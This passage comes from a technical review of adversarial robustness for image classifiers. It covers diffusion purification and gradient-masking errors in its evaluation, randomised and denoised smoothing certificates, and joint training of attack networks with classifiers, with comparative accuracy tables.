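| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients (Nie and colleagues) | 8/255 | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack (Lee and Kim) | 8/255 | 63.06% |
| PGD with EOT (Lee and Kim) | 8/255 | 46.84% |
| DiffBreak, low-frequency attack | Perceptual similarity | 0.0% |

Later papers report figures between 42% and 57% for PGD with EOT, depending on the classifier and settings. BPDA works poorly because it assumes that a cleaner's output is close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but that diffusion cleaners make structured changes even to clean images.

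Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) found further gradient errors in earlier attacks and released corrected code as *DiffBreak*. They also objected that the usual test cleans each adversarial example only once, even though DiffPure draws new noise each time and a real attacker can send the same image again. If the classifier gets an attacked image right in 90% of draws, it gets ten draws in a row right only 35% of the time. They suggested cleaning several copies and taking a majority vote, which helped somewhat.

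Their low-frequency attack, which builds the perturbation from broad, smooth patterns that a denoiser tends to keep as part of the picture, then defeated the majority vote too. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran this attack on a newer version of DiffPure with 64 images and got the 0.0% in the table. That figure isn't a robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attack limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and can change individual pixels by more than 8/255.

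### Gradients lost inside a loop

Some newer cleaners optimise the image directly. They start from the input z₀ and repeatedly reduce a loss R that is low for natural images:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇R(zₖ)

An attacker needs the derivative of each step, which is I − η∇²R(zₖ), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²R contains the second derivatives of R. PyTorch, the usual software library, treats the inner gradient ∇R(zₖ) as a constant by default. The derivative then becomes I, so the attack behaves as if the cleaner did nothing, as in BPDA with the identity function.

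Suppose the cleaner in the previous section's two-pixel example now takes 20 steps, each of which reduces the difference between the two pixels by a tenth and leaves their average unchanged. With the incomplete gradient, the attacker changes (0.50, 0.50) to (0.44, 0.56), as the oblivious attacker did. The cleaner turns this into roughly (0.49, 0.51), and the classifier still outputs "cat". With the complete gradient, the attacker darkens both pixels, and the attack succeeds as before.

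Wesego and Rooshenas found that derivatives were missing from the evaluation of CLIPure, which cleans images by optimising them with CLIP or a diffusion model. The reported accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 were 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0.0% when the derivatives were restored.

An attacker may not need the target cleaner's gradients. In the transfer test in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, perturbations computed at 4/255 through a cleaner with only three denoising steps succeeded on 63.6% of images behind DiffPure. Their average success rate across five diffusion cleaners, including DiffPure, was 72.6%. A PGD attack that ignored the cleaner succeeded on 6.0% of images behind DiffPure, where 4.8% of unattacked images were already misclassified. DiffBreak's looser limit therefore does not fully explain DiffPure's weakness.

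Diffusion cleaners work better when the perturbation wasn't designed to survive cleaning. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* tested them on photographs whose owners had added perturbations to prevent AI editing. The perturbations had been fitted to a different model from the diffusion transformer used for cleaning. Across 2,100 editing tasks, cleaning brought the edits much closer to those made from unprotected photographs.

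### The cleaners of 2026

NADD starts with far more noise than DiffPure. While removing it, NADD pulls the image towards a target, which is the input image plus a small random offset. The offset has a minimum length as well as a maximum, to keep the output from exactly matching the attacked input. The pull stops once the noise falls below a set level, and ordinary denoising removes the rest. Nguyen and colleagues found that robust accuracy was close to zero without that stop, because the model rebuilt the perturbation along with the image.

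It is hard to tell what the large initial noise contributes. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, the formula moves the image at least 85% of the remaining distance to the target at every corrected step. A few steps should therefore restore the received image, including its perturbation, and the final denoising would have to remove most of that perturbation. Yet Nguyen and colleagues measured the highest robust accuracy with a lot of initial noise.

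TARO optimises the image and uses two noise levels at once. An estimate made from a very noisy copy is smooth and mostly free of the perturbation, while an estimate from a less noisy copy keeps more detail. TARO moves the image towards

coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

with γ usually 1.4. If the coarse estimate of a pixel is 0.50 and the fine one is 0.60, the target is 0.64. In a test of several values, γ = 0.5 lost too much detail and lowered clean accuracy to 82.28%, while γ = 3 lowered robust accuracy to 55.79%. A variant, TARO-AA, adds a model of what perturbations look like, trained on attacked images.

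*AMRM-Pure* hides patches of an image, measures how badly a network fills them in, and changes the image in small steps to reduce that error. Perturbations disrupt how the network relates patches to each other, so attacked images have a high error. The network can be a masked autoencoder or MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns by filling in patches.

| Cleaner | Dataset and limit | Attack | Gradient through the whole cleaner | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
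|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EOT | Yes | 90.22% | 59.52% |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | Yes | 76.23% | 44.23% |
| TARO | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EOT | No, one-step approximation | 93.41% | 88.27% |
| TARO | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack with EOT | Yes, reported | 90.62% | 71.09% |
| TARO-AA | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack with EOT | Yes, reported | 91.01% | 87.50% |
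| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned MaskDiT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EOT | Yes, reported | 93.11% | 62.13% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned MaskDiT | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD with EOT | Yes, reported | 79.52% | 36.87% |

NADD's 44.23% on ImageNet is about two points higher than the 42.15% it lists for Lee and Kim's own cleaner. With 512 test images, chance could produce that difference. Nguyen and colleagues also call the result a record even when adversarial training is included, but the adversarially trained networks they compare it with date from 2019 to 2021.

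The TARO results need more caution. An 88.27% robust accuracy would beat the best adversarially trained classifier by more than ten points, but it comes from an attack with approximate gradients. With gradients through the whole cleaner, accuracy was 71.09%, or 91 of 128 images. TARO-AA's 87.50% under the same attack is stronger evidence. However, the published algorithm treats part of its loss as a constant at each step, so an attacker who differentiates the code as written would miss how that part depends on the input. This resembles the mistake in CLIPure's evaluation. When Wesego and Rooshenas removed this shortcut, accuracy dropped by only one or two points, but they report that check only for the approximate PGD attack.

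Each cleaning step in AMRM-Pure uses only the sign of a gradient, and the exact derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so exact differentiation would again treat the cleaner as the identity. The reported attack must have been stronger than that, because it left the untuned MaskDiT version with 50.57% accuracy, while BPDA left it with 83.44%. Presumably the attack used a smooth substitute for the sign function, in which case the score depends on how good that substitute was.

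Among these three papers, only Wesego and Rooshenas reply directly to DiffBreak. Their method TARO-AA kept 90.10% accuracy under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to zero, and their earlier method, AAOpt, kept 85.41%. They used 64 images and don't specify how the gradients passed through the optimisation loop. In a second test, they made adversarial examples on DiffPure and gave them to TARO-AA, which kept 94.7% accuracy, but this wasn't a white-box attack.

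### Accuracy and time on equal terms

*AMRM-Pure* offers the fairest comparison between an autoencoder and a diffusion model, because it uses both in the same cleaning method and, on each dataset, tests them with the same classifier, attack and perturbation limit. The times below are per-image averages for a batch of 32 on an A40 GPU, so a single image on its own could take longer.

| Network used for cleaning | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Seconds per image | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Seconds per image |
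|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 88.57% | 40.53% | 0.57 | 67.53% | 24.75% | 0.98 |
| MaskDiT | 92.03% | 50.57% | 1.03 | 75.52% | 32.29% | 2.48 |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned on attacks | 90.09% | 45.15% | 0.37 | 78.85% | 29.48% | 0.86 |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned on attacks | 93.11% | 62.13% | 0.93 | 79.52% | 36.87% | 1.95 |

The diffusion model did better in every accuracy column but took about 2 to 2.5 times as long. Some of its lead may come from other differences between the networks, such as size. The type of autoencoder also matters, since a convolutional one that also fills in missing regions had only 6.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

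How a diffusion model is used matters almost as much as the choice of model. MaskDiT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.57% with the patch-based search, but 42.99% when it cleaned images as DiffPure does, by adding noise and then removing it. The lower figure is only slightly above the masked autoencoder's 40.53%.

A cleaner that needs only one pass is much faster than any of these. AAA, the adversarially trained U-Net, kept about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, but only about 80% clean accuracy. NADD kept 59.52% robust accuracy and 90.22% clean accuracy without training on attacks. Its tests averaged each gradient over 20 draws of the noise, which AAA doesn't need because it has no randomness.

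Times from different papers are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an H100, about a quarter of DiffPure's time and a fortieth of the time for Lee and Kim's cleaner, which runs eight cycles. That figure is for 29 steps, but an appendix gives 2.5 seconds for only 20. TARO's published timing implies about 0.04 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100 for the 20 steps used in the main tests. Those tests also drew 20 samples for the defence, which would bring the total to almost a second.

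How diffusion cleaners compare with adversarially trained classifiers depends heavily on the attack. AutoAttack is usually a harder test than PGD with EOT for adversarially trained classifiers, but not for most diffusion cleaners. For example, the fine-tuned MaskDiT cleaner scores 75.83% under AutoAttack, which would match the best adversarially trained classifiers, but 62.13% under PGD with EOT.

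The lower of the two scores is therefore the fairer measure of each defence. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, NADD's lower score is 59.52% and the fine-tuned MaskDiT cleaner's is 62.13%. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture scores 63.38% in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 87.51%, but it classifies an image in one pass with no cleaning. The much larger network of Bartoldson and colleagues scores more than 11 points higher than both cleaners and is also more accurate than either on clean images.

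## When can a denoiser prove that a prediction will not change?

A stronger attack may lower a defence's measured robust accuracy, as happened with DiffPure. Some defences instead come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction for a particular image. A denoiser can be part of such a defence if the defender classifies many copies of the image with random noise added to each.

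### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard proof. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x.

Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The theorem states that g gives the same answer for x + δ as for x whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than

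R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of draws, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

With two classes, the proof is short. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f labels 90% of the original cloud "cat", so we have to assume the worst f that fits this fact. That is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "dog" on the side that the cloud moves towards. After the shift, its share of "cat" votes is

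Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A perturbation of length 0.3 can therefore lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the majority may change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its prediction.

### Counting the votes

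Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then count how often f returns that class on 100,000 new copies. They use the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and they assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up. If f classified 9,000 of 10,000 copies as "cat", the lower bound would be about 0.89, and the radius in the example would shrink from 0.64 to 0.61. The procedure abstains if the bound is not above one half.

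The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 3.8σ. A much larger radius requires a larger σ, which makes the image harder to recognise.

A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies per ImageNet photograph, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% at 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions by finding a perturbation, just inside the radius, that makes the vote nearly even.

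### Adding a denoiser

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f can classify noisy images correctly. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, many times the length of any perturbation it protects against. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Protecting an existing classifier this way therefore requires retraining it.

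Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, placed a denoiser before an unchanged classifier. Each noisy copy of the input passes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the final prediction is the majority vote. The theorem holds for any function f, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier combined.

In denoised smoothing, D only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution, whereas MagNet and the guided denoiser have to remove a pattern chosen by an attacker who may know their weights. The certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including one from a white-box attack on D. If D works badly, the votes spread across classes, and the radius shrinks or the majority goes to the wrong class, but the certificate remains valid. DiffPure also adds noise, but it has no vote count from which to compute a radius.

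Salman and colleagues trained D with two losses. The first is the usual pixel error between D's output and the clean image. The second, the stability loss, penalises D when the classifier labels the denoised copy differently from the clean image. As with the guided denoiser, the second loss left strange artefacts in the pictures but helped the classifier more than the first did.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives it for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

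| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained with other classifiers | 45% | 13% | 31% | 12% |
| Denoiser trained with this classifier | 56% | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 21% | 52% | 39% |

The denoiser nearly matched retraining the classifier on CIFAR-10 but was far behind on ImageNet. The second row matters for people who use a classifier without its weights. Salman and colleagues tried this with four commercial image-recognition services, using 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each, and the denoisers improved certified accuracy on all four.

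Salman and colleagues note that Lécuyer and colleagues had already placed denoising autoencoders before classifiers in an earlier form of smoothing, mainly to speed up training. Lécuyer's group trained the autoencoders with only a reconstruction loss and then fine-tuned the classifier.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model includes a denoiser for any noise level σ. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a publicly available denoiser and classifier without any further training. They ran the denoiser only once per noisy copy, computing D(x + σn, σ), where n is the random noise.

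The single pass blurs the image but mostly preserves its content. The usual many-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step, produces sharper images but tends to add details that weren't in the original. A many-step sampler that adds no noise did better than the single pass, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5. But it needs 35 passes through the diffusion model for every copy, which takes a lot of compute when each certificate needs thousands of copies.

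Diffusion models are better denoisers partly because they train on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on noise with σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 60.1% of the images the network denoised at that level. The classifier recognised 72.3% when the network had trained on the full range.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain comes from a much better classifier, which was also trained on extra data. At radius 3.0, certified accuracy was only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method. Certifying such a large radius requires noise with σ = 1.0, and at that level the denoiser sometimes generates an object of the wrong class.

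### Later improvements

Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps, but some of those images no longer show the original object. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) left out images that the classifier didn't assign to the original class, and added a form of adversarial training. They updated about 1% of the classifier's weights and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

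Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, apply adversarial training to the noise that the defender adds. If the denoiser estimates the noise n as n̂, its output is x + σ(n − n̂), so any error in the estimate remains in the image. They look for the noise that the denoiser handles worst by adjusting n with gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss, then fine-tune the classifier on the result.

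In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to produce similar internal features for more and less noisy versions of the same image. They then fine-tune it to classify noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so a second smoothed classifier, with its own certified radius, selects the noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Sun, Mao and Vechev checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

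The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
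| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they measured them on only 100 photographs, so each could be off by almost ten points. Their method did beat ordinary fine-tuning at all six radii they tested, by one to seven points.

Certified accuracy also depends on the size of the classifier. When Lei and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier about as large as their own smaller network, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 71.1% to 61.0%. Lei and colleagues' smaller network reached 63.0%, so their lower figure in the table doesn't mean that their method is worse.

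Most rows also combine several defences, because researchers report the best noise level for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at radius 0.5 comes from σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at radius 1.0. Their 13.1% at radius 3.0 comes from σ = 1.0, which certifies only 50.0% at radius 0.5. The row for Sun and colleagues describes a single system, which chooses σ for each image. Even so, in Sun and colleagues' tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better at every radius up to 1.5. Sun and colleagues' system did better only at radius 2.0, where the fixed level certified nothing.

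### How much the certificate covers

These radii are small. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same length spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each value by less than one step. A perturbation that changes every value by 4 steps has a length of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table.

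CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison with adversarial training. A certificate at radius 1.75 is just large enough to cover every perturbation within the usual 8/255 limit. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at that radius, whereas the best adversarially trained classifiers keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. The true gap is smaller, because the certificate also covers many perturbations outside the 8/255 limit and an unknown attack might lower the 75%.

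Gaussian noise gives certificates only for L2 distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes. Salman and colleagues suggest training the denoiser on whichever noise is used.

A certificate also doesn't mean that the answer is correct. If the classifier calls a husky a wolf in nearly every noisy copy, the wrong answer gets a large radius. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but computing it requires the correct labels, which a user doesn't have. If someone has already attacked the image the user receives, the certificate guarantees that the original would have got the same answer, provided the perturbation was shorter than the radius.

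### The cost of certification

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 validation images. Lei and colleagues ran Carlini and colleagues' method on a newer GPU, and it took almost four minutes per photograph with 10,000 copies. Lei and colleagues' own smaller network took six seconds because it denoises and classifies in one pass.

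Several papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling, sometimes by accepting a weaker guarantee. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions on other images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* studies substitute certificates that take less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues approximate the effect of the noise with a formula and sample from it in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and argue that the certificate remains valid. But their confidence bound covers only the sampling error, so the guarantee also depends on how closely the formula matches the real network.

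A prediction can also be certified without noise if the network is built so that its outputs can't change much faster than its inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews such networks. If no logit can move further than the image does, a lead of more than 2r for the top class certifies radius r in a single pass, with no sampling error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 by up to 8% over earlier ones. But they need special layers and their own training, so unlike a denoiser, they can't protect an existing classifier.

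## How does training attack and defence together compare with training one side?

Most of the attack networks in the earlier sections trained against a classifier with fixed weights, and most of the cleaners trained on attacks computed in advance. Joint training updates both sides in one run. An attack network learns to fool a classifier while the classifier learns to label the attacked images correctly. The aim is to match the robustness of adversarial training without running a PGD search on every image. In published tests, joint training has rarely beaten adversarial training with PGD. The clearest exceptions give the attack network the classifier's current gradient, so they closely resemble PGD training.

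### Ways to set up the contest

Lee, Han and Lee proposed an early design, the Generative Adversarial Trainer, in 2017. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021), it replaces the sign function in FGSM with a generator that turns the gradient into a perturbation. A penalty on the perturbation's L2 norm keeps it small, and the classifier trains on clean and perturbed images together.

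Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, object that Lee, Han and Lee's two networks don't share a single objective. Their own design does, and its generator receives only the image. With θ for the weights of the classifier f and φ for those of the generator G, it is

min over θ, max over φ: E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · L(f_θ(x + ε · G_φ(x)), y) ]

The generator is an encoder-decoder with a final tanh, so no pixel changes by more than ε. Wang and Yu set λ to 1, which gives clean and attacked images equal weight.

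This looks almost the same as the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but the maximum has moved outside the average. As with any attack network, one set of weights φ has to serve every image, so

max over φ of E[ L(f(x + ε · G_φ(x)), y) ] ≤ E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training reduces an estimate of the right side, while joint training reduces the left side. A small left side does not limit how large the right side can be.

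*FUNN* (Vigouroux and Picard, 2018), by contrast, trains two autoencoders against each other without labels. The attacker learns to change an image slightly, and the defender learns to recover the original. Both first learn to copy ordinary digits. Vigouroux and Picard then freeze the attacker's encoder and the defender's decoder and continue training the other two halves. The frozen decoder can rebuild the original digit only if the defender's encoder gives the changed digit nearly the same features as the clean one, so the encoder has to learn features that the perturbation doesn't disturb. A small classifier then trains on those features, using only clean digits.

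### What changes when both sides learn

| Training method | What stays frozen | Attacks used at each step | What the opponent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Nothing | None, the generator makes new images | Whether an image is real |
| AdvGAN | The target classifier | The generator's latest | The label, and whether the image is real |
| Guided denoiser | The classifier and the attacked images | A fixed collection | The classifier's features, logits or label |
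| Adversarial training with PGD | Nothing | A new search on the current weights | The label |
| Wang and Yu | Nothing | The generator's latest | The label |
| Vigouroux and Picard | Half of each autoencoder | The attacking autoencoder's latest | How well the image can be rebuilt |

An attack network trained on a frozen classifier can get steadily better at fooling it, and its final success rate indicates how vulnerable that classifier is. When both networks train together, each one's success depends on how good its opponent is at that moment. If the classifier withstands its training partner, the classifier may be robust or the partner may be weak.

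The difference matters because of which network people keep after training. GAN users keep the generator and usually discard the discriminator. Feng and colleagues, who poisoned training data, also kept the generator and discarded their imaginary victim classifier. In joint training for defence, people keep the classifier, which will later face attackers who had no part in the training.

A classifier retrained only on the latest attacks can forget earlier ones. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) ran 80 rounds of training on MNIST. In each round, they computed FGSM examples on the current classifier and retrained it on an equal mix of clean digits and those new examples. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest limit they used, the final classifier got only 3.1% of newly computed FGSM examples wrong but 68.8% of those from the first round. Nguyen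 and colleagues instead kept every earlier attack in the training data when they retrained their cleaner, but the data grew until the rounds became too slow.

Training on a fixed collection of adversarial examples doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and Yu trained a classifier on FGSM and PGD examples computed in advance on an undefended network. Against new PGD attacks on its own weights, it scored 11.35% on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% on MNIST, compared with 44.28% and 87.09% for joint training. Training against an attacker that changed during training clearly helped in this comparison, but neither method was consistently better on CIFAR-10 against attacks transferred from other networks.

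### Who moves first

Hamm and Mehra treat the contest as a game in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. Suppose the defender can choose between two classifiers and the attacker between two attack networks. The table gives the classifier's error rate for each pairing.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Classifier B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the defender commits to a classifier first, the attacker will respond to classifier A with attack 2, for an error of 0.9, and to classifier B with attack 1, for an error of 0.8. The defender should therefore choose B, the minimax solution, which guarantees an error of at most 0.8.

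If the attacker commits first, the defender will use A against attack 1 and B against attack 2. The errors are then 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker should choose attack 2, which guarantees an error of at least 0.2. This is the maximin solution. The maximin value is never higher than the minimax value, because moving second is never a disadvantage. The minimax value applies to a white-box attack, because the attacker studies the classifier's weights after the defender releases it.

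Suppose the players take turns instead, starting with classifier A and attack 1, at an error of 0.1. The attacker switches to attack 2, which raises the error to 0.9, and the defender switches to B, which lowers it to 0.2. The attacker then returns to attack 1 (0.8) and the defender to A (0.1), and the cycle can repeat forever. If training stops just after the defender's turn, the recorded error will be 0.1 or 0.2, although the attacker's next move would raise it to 0.9 or 0.8.

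A defender who picked classifier A at random with probability 3/7 would face an average error of 0.5 from either attack. This works only if the attacker can't find out which classifier is in use.

Neural networks change gradually instead of jumping between two options, but they can circle too. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. One player chooses x to minimise xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0. If the players start at (1, 0) and take tiny gradient steps at the same time, they move around a circle and never reach the solution. With larger steps of 0.1 they spiral outwards, and after 100 steps they are about 1.6 times as far from the solution as when they started.

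### A penalty on the attacker's gradient

Hamm and Mehra change the defender's loss to take account of the attack network's next move. Let u be the classifier's weights, v the attack network's weights and F(u, v) the average loss on attacked images. The classifier minimises

F(u, v) + (γ/2) · ‖∂F/∂v‖²

The gradient ∂F/∂v measures how much a small change to the attack network's weights could improve the attack. Hamm and Mehra derive the penalty by working out how the classifier should change if the attack network is about to take one gradient step. The penalty steers the classifier away from weights that do well against the current attack but would do badly against a slightly different one.

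In the example with xy, the gradient with respect to y is x, so the penalty adds (γ/2)x². With γ = 1 and steps of 0.1, the players spiral inwards, and after 100 steps they are about 0.01 from the solution.

Wang and Yu use the same penalty with γ = 0.01. It accounts only for small changes to the generator, and they noticed that the generator sometimes seemed unable to improve against the classifier but became much stronger after a few more steps. They therefore trained the generator for five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier step, and for 25 on MNIST. Each generator step needs a forward and backward pass through the classifier, so the extra steps use up much of the time that joint training was supposed to save.

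### What Hamm and Mehra found

Their attack network is small, with three hidden layers of 300 units, and it receives the correct label along with the image. They compared three ways of training an MNIST classifier and then trained a new attack network against each finished classifier. The table gives error rates, with the limits converted to a scale from 0 to 1. (The FGSM figures in the top row are the worst over several FGSM attacks.)

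| Classifier trained against | FGSM, limit 0.1 | New attack network, limit 0.1 | FGSM, limit 0.2 | New attack network, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with the penalty | 8.5% | 95.6% | 22.1% | 100.0% |
| An attack network, without the penalty | 9.6% | 1.6% | 33.4% | 89.7% |
| An attack network, with the penalty | 10.9% | 1.0% | 7.9% | 36.4% |

A classifier hardened against FGSM had almost no resistance to an attack network. Hamm and Mehra conclude that learned attacks are a separate kind of threat that researchers should test against. However, their gradient attack was the one-step FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues had found that training on FGSM with large perturbation limits gives no resistance to PGD either, so these classifiers may simply have been weak.

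Wang and Yu's results support this explanation. They trained four kinds of attack network, including a wide autoencoder and a generator that received only the label, against a CIFAR-10 classifier hardened with PGD. The most effective one lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.30% to 70.15%. Attack networks can therefore defeat classifiers trained on one-step attacks, but they add little against one trained on PGD.

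At a limit of 0.2, the penalty cut the worst error from 89.7% to 36.4%. At 0.15, it cut the worst error from 15.8% to 11.6%. At 0.05 and 0.1, the classifier trained without the penalty did slightly better.

On CIFAR-10, the gain disappeared. At the largest limit tested there, the jointly trained classifiers misclassified 77.5% of FGSM examples with the penalty and 77.1% without it, compared with 82.3% for an undefended classifier. Against a new attack network, their errors were only 26.6% and 25.8%, not far above the undefended classifier's 22.2% on clean images. Joint training had made them resistant to attack networks of one design but gave them almost no protection against FGSM. Training against FGSM with the penalty gave more balanced errors of 46.2% under FGSM and 60.7% under an attack network.

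### A defender that learned only to beat its partner

Jiang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they varied the attack network's input. One version receives only the image, and a second also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. A third applies the second version's network twice, recomputing the gradient in between. Each trains alongside a large CIFAR-10 classifier, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

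| Opponent during training | Accuracy on clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | 1,311 |
| Attack network, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| Attack network, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Attack network, image and gradient, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

The image-only attack network produced a classifier with no robustness. This network gets no direct information about the classifier's current weights, and its own weights reflect only earlier versions of the classifier. The classifier only has to recognise the pattern the attack network currently adds, and it can learn the new pattern when that changes. This process does not have to move the decision boundary away from the images in the many other directions that PGD can search.

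The classifier's accuracy on clean images fits this explanation. Robustness usually lowers it, but this classifier kept 94.53%, about what an ordinary one scores. In a test with a smaller image-only attack network, even PGD examples computed on a separate undefended classifier reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained this way to 25.95%. A PGD-trained classifier kept 84.73% on the same kind of attack.

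Giving the attack network the gradient removes the delay, because its input changes as soon as the classifier does. A network that learned only to output the sign of this gradient would be performing FGSM, and two passes would make a short PGD attack. Anything else the network learns adds to this. Jiang and colleagues also tested each trained classifier against its own attack network. The classifiers scored 49.68% with one step and 52.71% with two, slightly below their scores against 20-step PGD, so the attack networks were strong.

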